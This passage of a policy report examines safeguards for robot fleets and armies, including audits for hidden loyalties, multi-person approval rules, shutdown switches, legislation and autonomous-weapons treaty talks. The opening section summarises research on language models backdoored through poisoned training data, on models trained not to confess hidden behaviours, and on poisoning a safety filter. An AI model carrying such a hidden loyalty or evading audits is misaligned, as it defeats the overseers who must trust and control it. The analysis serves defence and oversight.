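Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor read 100 random conversations from each training set. When an eighth of the data was poisoned, meaning it taught the loyalty, five of the seven conversations the monitor rated most suspicious were poisoned. When only about 3 percent was poisoned, one of the three most suspicious was, which is enough to start an investigation. However, Lamerton and Roger warn that attackers may be able to hide a loyalty in data that looks innocent. They also tested only models that write text, so nobody knows how well either method would work on a robot controller.

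In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of hidden behaviours. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and had an AI investigator make ten guesses about each model. The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58 percent with the best tool. The improvement largely disappeared with the hardest models, which had been trained on examples of the behaviour and then trained more strongly not to confess it. The investigator was a fairly small model, so a better one might succeed more often, but allowing ten guesses also made success easier.

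For now, a clean audit is weak evidence that a robot has no hidden loyalty, especially if the auditor could only talk to the model. Forethought wants auditors to have the training data, the code and its change history. It cites an experiment in which a team without such access missed a model's hidden aim, while every team with the training data found it.

Those records matter most when the attacker works for the developer. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper from the think tank IAPS, notes that insiders can reach the training systems directly, whereas terrorists would probably have to poison public data. IAPS recommends combining model audits, data audits, secure infrastructure and monitoring during use, but calls all four "significantly underdeveloped". Attackers can also tamper with the monitoring. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites research in which 32 poisoned training examples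 were enough to plant a backdoor in an AI filter designed to catch dangerous content.

Once a model has passed its audit, an army can record a digital fingerprint of it and check that every robot still runs the same version. The check would catch a later substitution but not a hidden loyalty that the auditors missed.

The auditor's employer also matters. The American think tank FAI points out that the executive branch has a strong incentive to catch AI that favours a company or a foreign state. Its testers have much less incentive to look for loyalty to the president, their boss.

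### Buying from several suppliers

If an army buys robots from several suppliers, a hidden loyalty that one supplier builds in affects only part of the force. Forethought adds that the suppliers must also use AI from different developers. Otherwise, one developer could subvert all the robots through the suppliers that depend on it.

Suppose three suppliers each provide 10,000 of an army's 30,000 robots. A plotter who has subverted one supplier commands 10,000 robots, and the other 20,000 still obey the government. But they protect the government only if they intervene, because a small group can win when everyone else stays out of the fight. Forethought notes that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and that only ten soldiers carried out Ghana's coup in 1981.

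Where the robots are stationed therefore matters as much as who made them. If one company supplies every robot in the capital, two other suppliers at distant bases offer little protection. An army could mix suppliers at each site, but it would then have to keep three sets of spare parts and train technicians on three systems.

Using several suppliers also gives hijackers more platforms to attack. In the earlier example, dividing a fleet among ten independent platforms made the chance of losing the whole fleet negligible but made the loss of at least one platform almost ten times more likely. Dividing the fleet therefore makes sense for an army that can fight on with 90 percent of its robots, but not if a tenth of the force is enough to seize the government.

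### Orders that need several people's consent

A simpler protection against coups is to prevent any one person from commanding a large robot force. Forethought suggests two ways to do this. Each officer could command only a small group of robots, so a general would still have to work through human subordinates. Or large groups of robots could act only when several people approve, with more approvals for bigger changes in the mission and perhaps a court that can veto illegal orders.

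Suppose five people each hold a key, and the robots act only if at least three of them agree. Suppose also that each has a 20 percent chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. The chance that three or more are corrupt is:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 5.8%

With a single key-holder, the chance of misuse would be 20 percent. The five-person rule cuts it by more than two-thirds.

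The robots also can't act unless three of the five key-holders respond. If each key-holder is unreachable 20 percent of the time, again independently, at least three are unreachable about 5.8 percent of the time. The two figures match because losing any three key-holders is enough to cause either problem. Changing the number of required approvals reduces one risk and increases the other.

| Approvals needed | Chance that corrupt holders can misuse the force | Chance that the force is paralysed |
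|---|---|---|
| One person holds the only key | 20% | 20% |
| 1 of 5 | 67.2% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 5 | 26.3% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 26.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 67.2% |

Corrupt key-holders can also refuse to approve a lawful order, such as sending robots to defend parliament. If each holder has a 20 percent chance of being corrupt and a separate 20 percent chance of being unreachable, the chance that a lawful order fails under the three-of-five rule rises to about 25 percent.

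The calculation depends heavily on the key-holders being independent. Suppose the president appointed three of the five and they always do what he wants. If there is a 20 percent chance that he wants to misuse the force, the chance of misuse is 20 percent, the same as with one key. If he controls only two, it is about 10 percent. Requiring five signatures on an order can therefore add very little protection if the same person can dismiss all five signatories.

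Five key-holders who work in one building may also all become unreachable at once if an enemy bombs it or cuts its communications. Choosing key-holders from different institutions and keeping them in different places would help with both problems.

Under a similar rule, no officer on an American nuclear missile crew can launch alone. This protects against a rogue officer, but the president can order a launch without anyone else's approval. A robot force could have the same weakness if the rule applied to its operators but not to the person who commands them.

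Requiring three people to approve every shot would be too slow in a fight that lasts seconds. The requirement is more practical for less frequent decisions, such as arming the robots, sending them into the capital or replacing their software. A commander could then direct an ordinary battle without waiting for approval, but couldn't single-handedly turn the same force against parliament.

### Who can switch the robots off

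Forethought recommends that autonomous weapons have a hard-coded remote off switch controlled by people, so that shutting them down doesn't depend on the AI behaving as its trainers intended. The officials in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted something similar for robots and data centres in an emergency.

A switch that stops every robot at once would be very useful against hijackers, but it would also be among the most valuable things for them to steal. A foreign enemy could use it to disable an army at the start of an invasion. Plotters could switch off the robots guarding parliament and send in a few dozen loyal men with rifles.

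If any one of the five key-holders can stop the force, a single corrupt key-holder can too, and under the assumptions above there is a 67 percent chance that at least one is corrupt. The right number of approvals for a shutdown depends on what happens when the robots stop. A city might accept a low threshold for delivery robots, since a needless stop mostly means late parcels. An army at war might lose a battle if its robots stopped, so it has good reason to require several approvals even for a shutdown.

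Dividing control of the shutdown switch among several keys would reduce the damage if one were stolen. One key could stop the robots in a single district, while a national shutdown would require several. Each robot could also have its own physical button, which nobody could use to stop a whole army remotely. Such a button works well on a warehouse robot but is much less useful on an armed robot that won't let anyone approach.

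### How the protections get in each other's way

Cable-only updates have a similar problem, because they slow down urgent repairs as well as malicious updates. Suppose 100,000 robots each return to a charging station once a day, at times spread evenly over 24 hours. A malicious update would reach about 4,200 robots an hour. If the owner stopped it after three hours, 12,500 robots would have the bad software, whereas a wireless update might already have reached all of them. But an urgent repair would also take a full day to reach every robot. RAND argues, correctly, that charging stations would ensure that urgent repairs get installed, but each robot would get the repair only when it returned, and army robots at the front might not return for days.

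RAND's measures also conflict over radio. They would stop robots receiving wireless signals from unauthorised sources, but they also require receivers for human control, keep-out warnings and safe shutdown, and every receiver is a possible way in for an attacker. Keep-out signals are especially hard to secure because refineries, airports and many other sites would need to send them. If anyone can send one, a prankster with a transmitter can clear a street of delivery robots. Giving each site its own key would restrict who can send the signals, but one of the sites will eventually lose its key.

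Least functionality favors giving a robot little onboard computing. This makes the robot less useful to a hijacker, but it may then depend on a remote computer for complicated tasks. A better onboard computer removes that dependence and helps the robot work through jamming, but it also makes recall harder and lets a capable AI run on the robot and control it without a connection.

The table compares the measures across the four threat models. "Both" means a measure could help or harm, depending on who controls it or how an army uses it. Nobody has tested these effects on a large robot force, so the entries are judgements based on how each measure works.

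| Measure | Fleet takeover | Loss of control | AI-enabled coup | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cable-only updates | Helps | Helps | Neutral | Neutral |
| Authenticated control channels | Helps | Helps | Neutral | Helps |
| Limits on speed and force | Helps | Helps | Neutral | Neutral |
| Keep-out signals | Helps | Helps | Both | Neutral |
| Central shutdown switch | Both | Helps | Harms | Both |
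| Status beacons | Helps | Helps | Neutral | Helps |
| No AGI in controllers | Helps | Helps | Helps | Neutral |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Helps | Helps | Helps | Neutral |
| Several suppliers | Both | Helps | Helps | Harms |
| Consent of several people | Helps | Helps | Helps | Both |
| More autonomy to resist jamming | Helps | Harms | Harms | Harms |

Encryption does nothing to stop a coup ordered by a president, because he already has a valid key. He could use keep-out signals to hold other forces' robots away from the capital, although a permanent signal around parliament might protect the building. Speed and force limits get a neutral rating for coups because an army would probably exempt its combat robots.

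Status beacons could prevent some escalation if they convinced a rival that approaching robot boats were carrying cameras and not explosives, but an army at war would turn its beacons off to avoid giving away its positions. More suppliers could make escalation worse by adding combinations of systems that nobody has tested together. Requiring several people's approval gives leaders time to think before they enlarge a fight, but a rival that knows it can paralyse the force by killing three approvers has a reason to strike first.

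### What exists in law, standards and products

California has gone furthest in making keep-out signals legally binding, though only for self-driving vehicles on its roads. Local emergency officials can declare a temporary area that the vehicles must not enter (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). The manufacturer then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave and avoid the area (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026, a law firm's summary). Companies must also answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds. These emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*).

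California can restrict the size of a company's autonomous fleet and where, how fast and in what weather its vehicles drive, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*. A cap on fleet size is unusual because, although it is a road safety rule, it also limits how many vehicles one attacker could take over.

The keep-out rule should help with a fire or a traffic accident, but much less with a hijacking. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that officials send the order to the company, which then has to direct its vehicles. If hijackers have locked the company out, the order never reaches the cars. The two-minute deadline also leaves little time to check whether a message came from the fire department. RAND's version, in which the site broadcasts directly to the robots, would not depend on the company but would need a secure receiver in every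 vehicle.

Drones have moved in the opposite direction. DJI's software used to stop most of its American customers from flying over places such as airports, nuclear power plants and wildfires. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones in restricted areas* reports that in January 2025 the company replaced those barriers with warnings that the pilot can ignore. DJI (2025) said the change followed a similar one in the European Union and that the new maps used official US aviation data. The case shows how easily a manufacturer can withdraw a protection that no law requires, although the barriers were never designed to stop a hijacker who controlled the software.

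Status beacons are already compulsory for most drones in the United States under a rule called Remote ID, which requires them to broadcast their identity and position. Speed and force limits are well established in factories. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, sets requirements for emergency stops and for robots that work near people, and a 2025 revision added cybersecurity. Because the standard covers industrial robots, it provides little guidance for a humanoid in a home or a drone over a crowd.

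European law may conflict with one of RAND's ideas. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, due to apply in full from December 2027, requires connected products to install security updates automatically by default where appropriate. A maker could deliver these updates at a wired charging station, but wireless updates are quicker and cheaper, so many makers will probably choose them.

For robots already in use, Recorded Future advises buyers to check for identical built-in keys, watch for data going abroad and have a plan for taking a whole fleet out of service. It gives the hypothetical example of a weapons factory that buys 100 humanoids, discovers that outsiders have taken control of them and has to stop production for weeks while people return to the work. A company can switch off its robots only if it can manage without them for a while, so spare human workers are a security measure too, although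 no technical standard is likely to require them.

### RAND's doubts about its own measures

Vermeer and colleagues offer their list of limits as examples that would need careful study. Their biggest doubt is that limits would make robots less useful, since the features that make a robot dangerous in the wrong hands are mostly the ones that make it useful. They conclude that there are few, if any, "no regrets" options, meaning restrictions worth having even if the feared attacks never come. A country that limits its own robots might also lose business to one that doesn't.

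Enforcement would also be difficult. If checking one robot took two hours, inspecting a million of them would take 1,000 inspectors about a year. Governments could instead test one example of each model, but they would miss robots altered after sale. Inspectors can use digital fingerprints to check software with little effort, but these won't reveal an extra radio or a stronger motor.

RAND expects that some criminals would build robots that break the rules, while respectable companies might obey the wording of a ban but defeat its purpose. AGI is especially hard to ban because there is no agreed test for it. A maker could call its controller a narrow navigation system, even if the same software could plan a burglary. A limit on onboard computing power would be easier to inspect, but it would become weaker as engineers found ways to run better AI on smaller computers.

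RAND still argues for starting now, because the industry is young and changing a design is cheaper before millions of robots are in use. That argument is strongest for protections that cost little and remain useful if AGI never arrives, such as separate keys for each robot. It is weaker for a ban on capable general-purpose robots, because a country would immediately lose their benefits to protect itself against an attack that may never be possible.

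## Domestic institutions that would have to change

Technical limits protect a country only if some institution can require them and check compliance. Most institutions that might do this were designed to control people. They count soldiers, question witnesses, license drivers and promote officers, and they have fewer people to control when robots do the work.

### Legislatures

A legislature can limit an army by limiting how many soldiers it has. Every year the US Congress sets the size of each service and votes the money to pay its members. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), a draft spending bill for 2027, would provide $56.1 billion for Army personnel, $42.9 billion for Navy personnel and $17.6 billion for Marine Corps personnel. If Congress refused the money, the troops would go unpaid and most would eventually leave.

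Robots don't count towards troop limits and don't need pay. According to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*, the Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme aims to buy about 340,000 small drones for $1 billion, or roughly $2,900 each. At that price, one year of the Army's personnel budget would buy 19 million drones. Small drones can't do most of what soldiers do, but a limit on troops no longer limits how much force a government can buy.

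Congress would still have control through the budget, since robots need spare parts, ammunition and updates. That control weakens when Congress provides the money all at once. In October 2026 Hegseth asked for roughly $50 billion for autonomous systems as a one-time investment outside the annual budget. He wants to go from buying thousands of these systems to fielding hundreds of thousands and eventually millions. The request relies on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve some spending by a simple majority.

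The Pentagon says that funding outside the annual spending bills gives it more flexibility. House appropriators called the strategy "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, and their Senate counterparts want to move much of the money back into annual spending. The appropriators are concerned about stable funding rather than coups, but an annual vote would also give Congress regular chances to stop paying for a force that had become dangerous.

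Congress could cap the number of armed robots, although a software update might make the same number of machines far more dangerous. Forethought wants legislatures to build their own technical expertise and have access to the same AI capabilities as the executive. The main objection to legislative control is that armies at war may change their drones every few weeks, and no legislature could approve each new design in time. A legislature could still vote once a year on the size and purpose of the force and leave the designs to the army.

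### Courts

Courts depend on officials to carry out their judgments and on witnesses to explain what happened. Before South Korea's Constitutional Court removed President Yoon from office, it heard from officers who had received his orders. If he had sent robots instead of soldiers, the court would have had fewer people to question. The robots' records might be more accurate than an officer's memory, but the people under investigation might control those records.

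A judge can threaten an officer with prison for obeying an unlawful order, which might make the officer hesitate, but the threat has no effect on a robot. This is one reason Forethought suggests that courts might veto some military orders in advance.

The main objection to requiring a judge's approval for the use of robots is that judges know little about military operations and can't decide quickly enough. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves secret surveillance, shows one way to handle urgent cases. In an emergency, officials can start the surveillance first and apply for approval within seven days. Seven days would be far too late to stop a coup, so any emergency exception for robots would have to exclude sending them into parliament or the courts. Requiring approval only for armed robots used at home would also leave commanders free to fight a foreign enemy.

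### Defence ministries

Defence ministries traditionally divide power among services and many layers of officers. A single headquarters for robots could remove some of these divisions. The Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth announced in September would have "service-like authorities", according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress*. These would give it control over people, money and purchasing as well as operations. The target date is 1 October 2027, but Congress has to approve the command first.

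The Senate Armed Services Committee had already proposed a similar command in its version of the annual defence policy bill. Critics quoted in Common Dreams' *Have You Even Heard of RASCOM?* expect it to duplicate existing work and keep seeking a larger role. Justin Logan of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, predicts that it would act as a "sales team" for robots. Congressional negotiators were still working on the final bill in November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

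A headquarters that buys the robots, trains their operators and commands them could also decide whom they obey, though the critics mostly worry about waste. The Pentagon's plan might still keep that power divided, as Forethought recommends. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service would set up its own component of the command. The central headquarters could then set common standards while commanders in each service kept control of their own robots.

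### Police and interior forces

A police force is limited by how many officers it can recruit and by what they are willing to do to people they live among. Robots would let an interior ministry patrol a hostile city from the capital. In the United States, the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally bars the army from enforcing the law at home. It doesn't cover police forces or civilian agencies, so a president could avoid it by giving armed robots to the Department of Homeland Security.

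California requires police to get approval from an elected local body before acquiring military equipment, which includes remotely piloted vehicles. In November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted to let police use robots to kill in extreme circumstances. The board reversed the decision a week later, after protests.

Police have a serious argument against a complete ban. In 2016, Dallas police used a remote-controlled robot carrying a bomb to kill a gunman who had killed five officers. Without the robot, they might have had to send more officers towards him. But an officer steered the robot, so Amodei's proposal to ban fully autonomous weapons at home would still have allowed its use.

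Singapore's very low birth rate gives it a stronger reason than most countries to want police robots. In 2025 its Home Team Science and Technology Agency, which develops equipment for the police and other emergency services, announced plans to field humanoids from about 2027, initially under remote human control. Singapore is a city-state with a single national police force, so no city council could refuse the robots as San Francisco's supervisors did. Any outside check would have to come from parliament or the courts.

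### Product regulators

Regulators usually test a product before sale and assume that later copies will be the same, but an update can change a robot overnight. It can also be unclear which agency is responsible for a robot. In the United States, separate bodies oversee drones, cars, household products and factory safety, and the same humanoid might work in both a factory and a home.

The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates radio equipment, has taken the largest step so far. On 28 July 2026 it added foreign-made mobile robots to its Covered List of equipment that threatens national security (FCC fact sheet, 2026). New models of these robots can't get the radio approval they need for sale in the United States. The rule applies to robots from every foreign country, although it is widely understood to be aimed at China, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology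 in the Crosshairs*.

The rule reduces dependence on foreign suppliers but does little about shared flaws. An American company could put the same secret key in every robot without breaking the rule, while a well-protected German robot would need an exemption. Models that the FCC approved before 28 July can stay on the market, and a waiver lets their makers send certain software updates until at least January 2029, according to Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026). Those updates are needed to repair known flaws, but allowing them preserves the access that a hostile supplier would need.

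Foreign companies can apply for exemptions if they commit to moving production to the United States. The FCC has exempted European and Asian companies' robots, according to Steptoe's *Robotics Proclamation Adds Urgency To FCC Conditional Approval Planning* (2026). On 22 October the FCC let Intel modify automated vehicles already in use in its factories, according to Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026). Six days later President Trump declared robot imports a national security concern. He ordered trade negotiations but had imposed no new tariffs on robots by mid-November.

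Congress is considering several bills as well:

| Bill | What it would do | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| National Commission on Robotics Act | Create a temporary commission of 18 members to advise on US competitiveness | Introduced in the House in February 2026 and the Senate in June |
| American Security Robotics Act | Stop federal agencies buying or operating ground robots from adversary states | Introduced in spring 2026 |
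| GUARD Act | Review humanoids and four-legged robots from adversary states, and restrict any not reviewed within a year | House subcommittee hearing in July 2026 |
| CATT Act | Limit future Covered List additions to products from companies that foreign adversaries control, and require public comment | Introduced in the House in September 2026 |

The American Security Robotics Act would let the military and police study Chinese robots that can't exchange data with China, according to Reuters' *Lawmakers Push Bill to Ban Government Use of Chinese Robots* (2026). It would not stop companies or households from buying them. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies* that the House had also passed a bill banning the US military from using Chinese robots. The CATT Act would keep robots on the Covered List if they are already on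 it, according to Mondaq's *New Proposed Bipartisan Legislation Would Revise How Products Are Placed*.

These measures mostly deal with foreign suppliers and American competitiveness. Even the proposed commission's main task would be to keep a technological lead, according to FedScoop's *House lawmakers lay groundwork to create robotics commission*. The measures' main provisions don't address whom the government's own robots should obey.

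China has concentrated on standards. In late 2025 its industry ministry named a committee to write standards for humanoids, with leaders of the manufacturers Unitree and AgiBot as vice-chairs. Manufacturers are thus helping to write the rules for their own products, though they also know the machines best. The committee's first framework, published in early 2026, covers parts, complete robots, safety and ethics. For registration, China could build on its drone rules, which since 2017 have required owners of all but the lightest drones to register under their real names.

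The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for risky AI systems but excludes those used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An army's robot dog is therefore exempt, but the Act applies if border police later use the same robot for ordinary law enforcement. Because EU treaties leave national security to member states, the Act leaves each of the 27 governments to write its own rules for the robots most useful in a coup. A government might also try to avoid the Act by describing police work as national security.

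### RAND's aviation model

Vermeer and colleagues argue that robots need dedicated authorities. They point to three US bodies:

- The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft and licenses pilots.
- The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents.
- The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens passengers.

RAND argues that someone has to weigh the economic benefits of robots against the security risks and be accountable for the decision. It accepts that the comparison is imperfect.

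Aircraft are much easier to oversee than robots. The United States has a few hundred thousand civil aircraft, flown by licensed pilots. Aircraft often change hands, but each new owner has to register. A used robot might be sold to a stranger through an online auction, and its maker and the government might not know who has it.

Investigating every accident would also be impractical. The NTSB handles well over 1,000 civil aviation accidents a year. If the United States had ten million robots and one in 1,000 had a serious accident each year, there would be 10,000 cases.

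The analogy works better for fleets than for individual robots, because many robots share one update system. If ten million robots got their updates from 50 companies, a regulator could inspect 50 update systems. If a bad update caused 1,000 accidents, one investigation might explain them all. Checking updates before they reach the robots would be the equivalent of airport screening.

A flaw in the flight-control software shared by Boeing 737 MAX aircraft contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had left much of the safety assessment to Boeing, and a robot authority might depend on manufacturers in the same way. But after the second crash, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days. This worked because airlines obeyed the order, whereas people who had hijacked robots would ignore an order to stop using them.

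An independent accident investigator is the most useful part of the model. Five months after its Wuhan outage, Baidu had not explained the cause. An investigator with legal powers could have demanded the company's records and published the cause. The United States created a similar body for hacking, the Cyber Safety Review Board, in 2022. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese hacking of American telephone companies. Congress had not established the board by statute or given it power to demand evidence. An investigator of robot accidents would need both a statutory basis and that power if it might have to investigate the government.

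### Crisis-management bodies

Emergency services rely on help from neighbouring areas. A city that runs out of fire engines can borrow some from the next city, but a fault in a national robot fleet could affect both cities at once. If fire departments used those robots, they would lose equipment just as demand rose.

Officials in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise lacked a way to stop infected machines or quickly examine an unfamiliar AI. A crisis body could prepare by keeping a list of every large fleet, its suppliers and the people who can shut it down. It could also require companies to practise a shutdown in one district, which would show whether the contacts and the equipment worked.

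The main objection to a national shutdown power is that a president planning a coup could declare a robot emergency and shut down every machine he didn't control. To guard against this, the crisis body could advise on a shutdown, but others would have to approve it.

### Rules for governments that use AI

Forethought proposes that governments publish principles for their own use of AI. Government AI should perform only legitimate state functions and not serve a party or keep officials in power. Developing powerful AI weapons should require oversight from several parts of government, so that a small group of officials can't develop them alone.

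Published rules on how the state may use robots would give civil servants and judges a standard to cite before a coup is under way. Suppose an interior ministry used patrol robots to record who attended opposition meetings. Officials could call this ordinary security work if no rule existed, but a published ban on partisan use would make the surveillance harder to defend. The ban would still do little if nobody outside the ministry could see how it used the robots.

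Forethought also wants more oversight of the leading AI projects. Companies would disclose what their models can do, what rules the models are supposed to follow and how the companies use their computing power. For example, an unexplained increase in computing power for weapons design might reveal a secret project before it produced any robots. Governments would need enough technical staff to understand these reports. Forethought also advises against merging the leading projects into one unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

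Forethought notes that laws are harder to adopt than company policies, but also harder to remove. It considers contracts useful because a government can't change their terms alone. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that this protection is limited, since a government can look for a less demanding supplier. A law would bind every supplier, though Forethought admits that strict rules could make AI less useful, which would give a leader a respectable reason to remove them.

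### New agencies or existing ones

The strongest case against a new robot agency is that it would slow an industry that security also depends on. A six-month approval process might be acceptable for a household humanoid, but people could die if it delayed a supply robot in Ukraine. Restrictions on suppliers are also expensive. *Proposal by some US lawmakers to ban govt use*, from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that a supply chain for Tesla's Optimus humanoid would cost nearly three times as much without China. The newspaper has an obvious interest in opposing the restrictions, but the estimate comes from an American bank. Because the estimate covers only the cost of excluding China, it doesn't show what safety rules that apply to everyone would cost.

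Existing agencies can also act sooner than a new one could. The FCC has already restricted foreign robots, and in December 2025 Waymo issued a software recall under ordinary US car safety rules after its robotaxis passed stopped school buses. Estonia, with about 1.3 million people, amended its traffic law in 2017 to allow delivery robots on pavements, with limits on weight and speed. A country that small would struggle to staff a full robot authority and would probably have to rely on tests done elsewhere, much as it relies on foreign manufacturers.

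Agencies adapted to regulate robots are still limited by their original roles. The FCC can restrict robots because they communicate by radio, so its authority doesn't cover a robot that has no radio and follows instructions stored on board. When the Department of War reviews applications for exemptions, it considers a company's plans for American factories as well as security. A company might therefore win approval partly by promising jobs, which have nothing to do with whether its robots are safe.

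A government could start by having one existing agency coordinate the others and creating a small, independent accident investigator. The investigator would have no power to approve products, so it would delay few of them. But it would begin work only after an accident, and a coup might leave nobody with the power to ask for an investigation.

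## International rules and the problem of checking them

A government can regulate robots in its own country, but it can't inspect a rival's drone base without the rival's permission. For more than ten years, states have discussed limits on autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects.

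### How the weapons convention works

The convention is a framework, and its separate protocols contain the rules. The existing protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. A state must accept at least two protocols when it joins and can stay out of the others. A new protocol on autonomous weapons would therefore bind only the states that accepted it.

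The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection defeats a text that the other 127 support. This rule keeps the biggest arms producers in the talks, because nobody can outvote them. It also lets each of them block limits on its own weapons.

The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority vote, but they aren't binding. On 29 October 2026, its disarmament committee called for negotiations on autonomous weapons by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained, according to The Straits Times' *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*.

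Overall support has hardly changed in recent years. The committee passed a similar resolution by 161 votes to 3 in 2024, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, and by 156 to 5 in 2025. The United States voted for the 2024 resolution but has opposed the later ones, which matters more than the small change in the totals. Of the five states that voted against in October, only North Korea is outside the convention, so any of the other four could block a treaty there.

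### The Review Conference of November 2026

In early September, a group of government experts agreed on the elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The convention's Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, was supposed to decide what to do with those elements.

The talks ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November. Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, and diplomats spent hours that night arguing over a few words, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* had reported beforehand that Russia was using procedure to stop the European Union from denouncing the war in Ukraine at the conference.

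The parties gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The United States had proposed five years of work on a non-binding instrument, while the Red Cross and campaigners wanted a binding one within a year. The two-year deadline was fairly clearly a compromise, but the parties postponed the dispute over whether the instrument should be binding.

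Sources disagree even on how to describe the result. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it a mandate to begin drafting. The News International described it as a pledge of further discussions. Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters the path to a binding instrument "is still open; it's not closed". Any protocol would still need the consent of all 128 parties.

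### What the different sides want

Around 100 countries support binding rules on autonomous weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants the rules to include "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, would ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control. Supporters want to act before the weapons become too common to regulate. The UN human rights office also worries that armed groups and criminals will get them.

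The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately foresee or control, and those designed or used to attack people directly. It wants restrictions on other autonomous weapons. A warship could therefore keep its automatic missile defences, but an army could not send out a drone to find and kill enemy soldiers by itself.

The United States has long argued that the existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that a new treaty is unnecessary. In Shenzhen in November, President Trump said that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He was speaking about the technology in general, but a binding weapons treaty would be hard to reconcile with that position.

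Russia also considers existing law sufficient and objects to moving the subject to the General Assembly. In 2023 it told the disarmament committee that the resolution sought to undermine what states had created under the convention, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). Russia defends the convention as the proper forum but uses procedure to slow the work there.

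China says it favours a binding instrument "when conditions have matured". Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls this a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". China's narrow definition of a fully autonomous weapon would also let it support a ban while keeping most of the weapons other states want to restrict.

### A treaty outside the convention

Some observers and former military officials want states to consider negotiating rules on autonomous weapons outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did this after the convention's parties agreed in 1996 only to restrict the mines. They finished a separate treaty banning them the next year, and another group of states banned cluster munitions in 2008.

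The United States, Russia and China have not joined the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and approved sending anti-personnel mines in 2024. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could stop many countries from buying them and make it harder for producers to find customers, but it would not bind the states with the largest robot programmes unless they chose to join.

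### Which threats a treaty would address

A ban on certain weapons would do little about hijacked civilian robots. Delivery drones and driverless cars aren't weapons when their owners buy them, and a criminal who takes over a fleet is already breaking the law. Agreements against cybercrime are more relevant. The Budapest Convention of 2001, for example, requires its members to outlaw hacking and help one another investigate it, though that help may come long after the attack.

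A ban would also do little to stop a ruler from using force at home. The weapons convention covers armed conflicts and excludes riots and similar disturbances, so a protocol with the same scope wouldn't apply to robots sent against a crowd. Human Rights Watch has argued that a treaty should cover policing as well as war. Even under such a treaty, a president could use robots whose operators approved every target, and a plotter willing to break the constitution might also ignore the treaty.

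The Red Cross's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons would help against a loss of control if it kept armies from fielding machines they couldn't stop. But AI agents would not be parties to a treaty, and they could still act through civilian robots or computers.

A weapons treaty is better suited to preventing escalation between armies than to addressing the other threats. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that the 2025 resolution listed miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict among its concerns. However, a ban on targeting people would not stop one side's robot boats from sinking the other's, and a fight could grow through many such attacks before it killed anyone. Limits on where autonomous weapons operate, for how long and what they may attack would therefore do more to prevent escalation than that ban.

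### What an inspector could count

The weapons convention has no inspectors. Suppose a stricter treaty had them, and that it allowed remotely piloted attack drones but banned drones that choose people as targets. A state declares 10,000 drones, all remotely piloted, and inspectors arrive to check the declaration.

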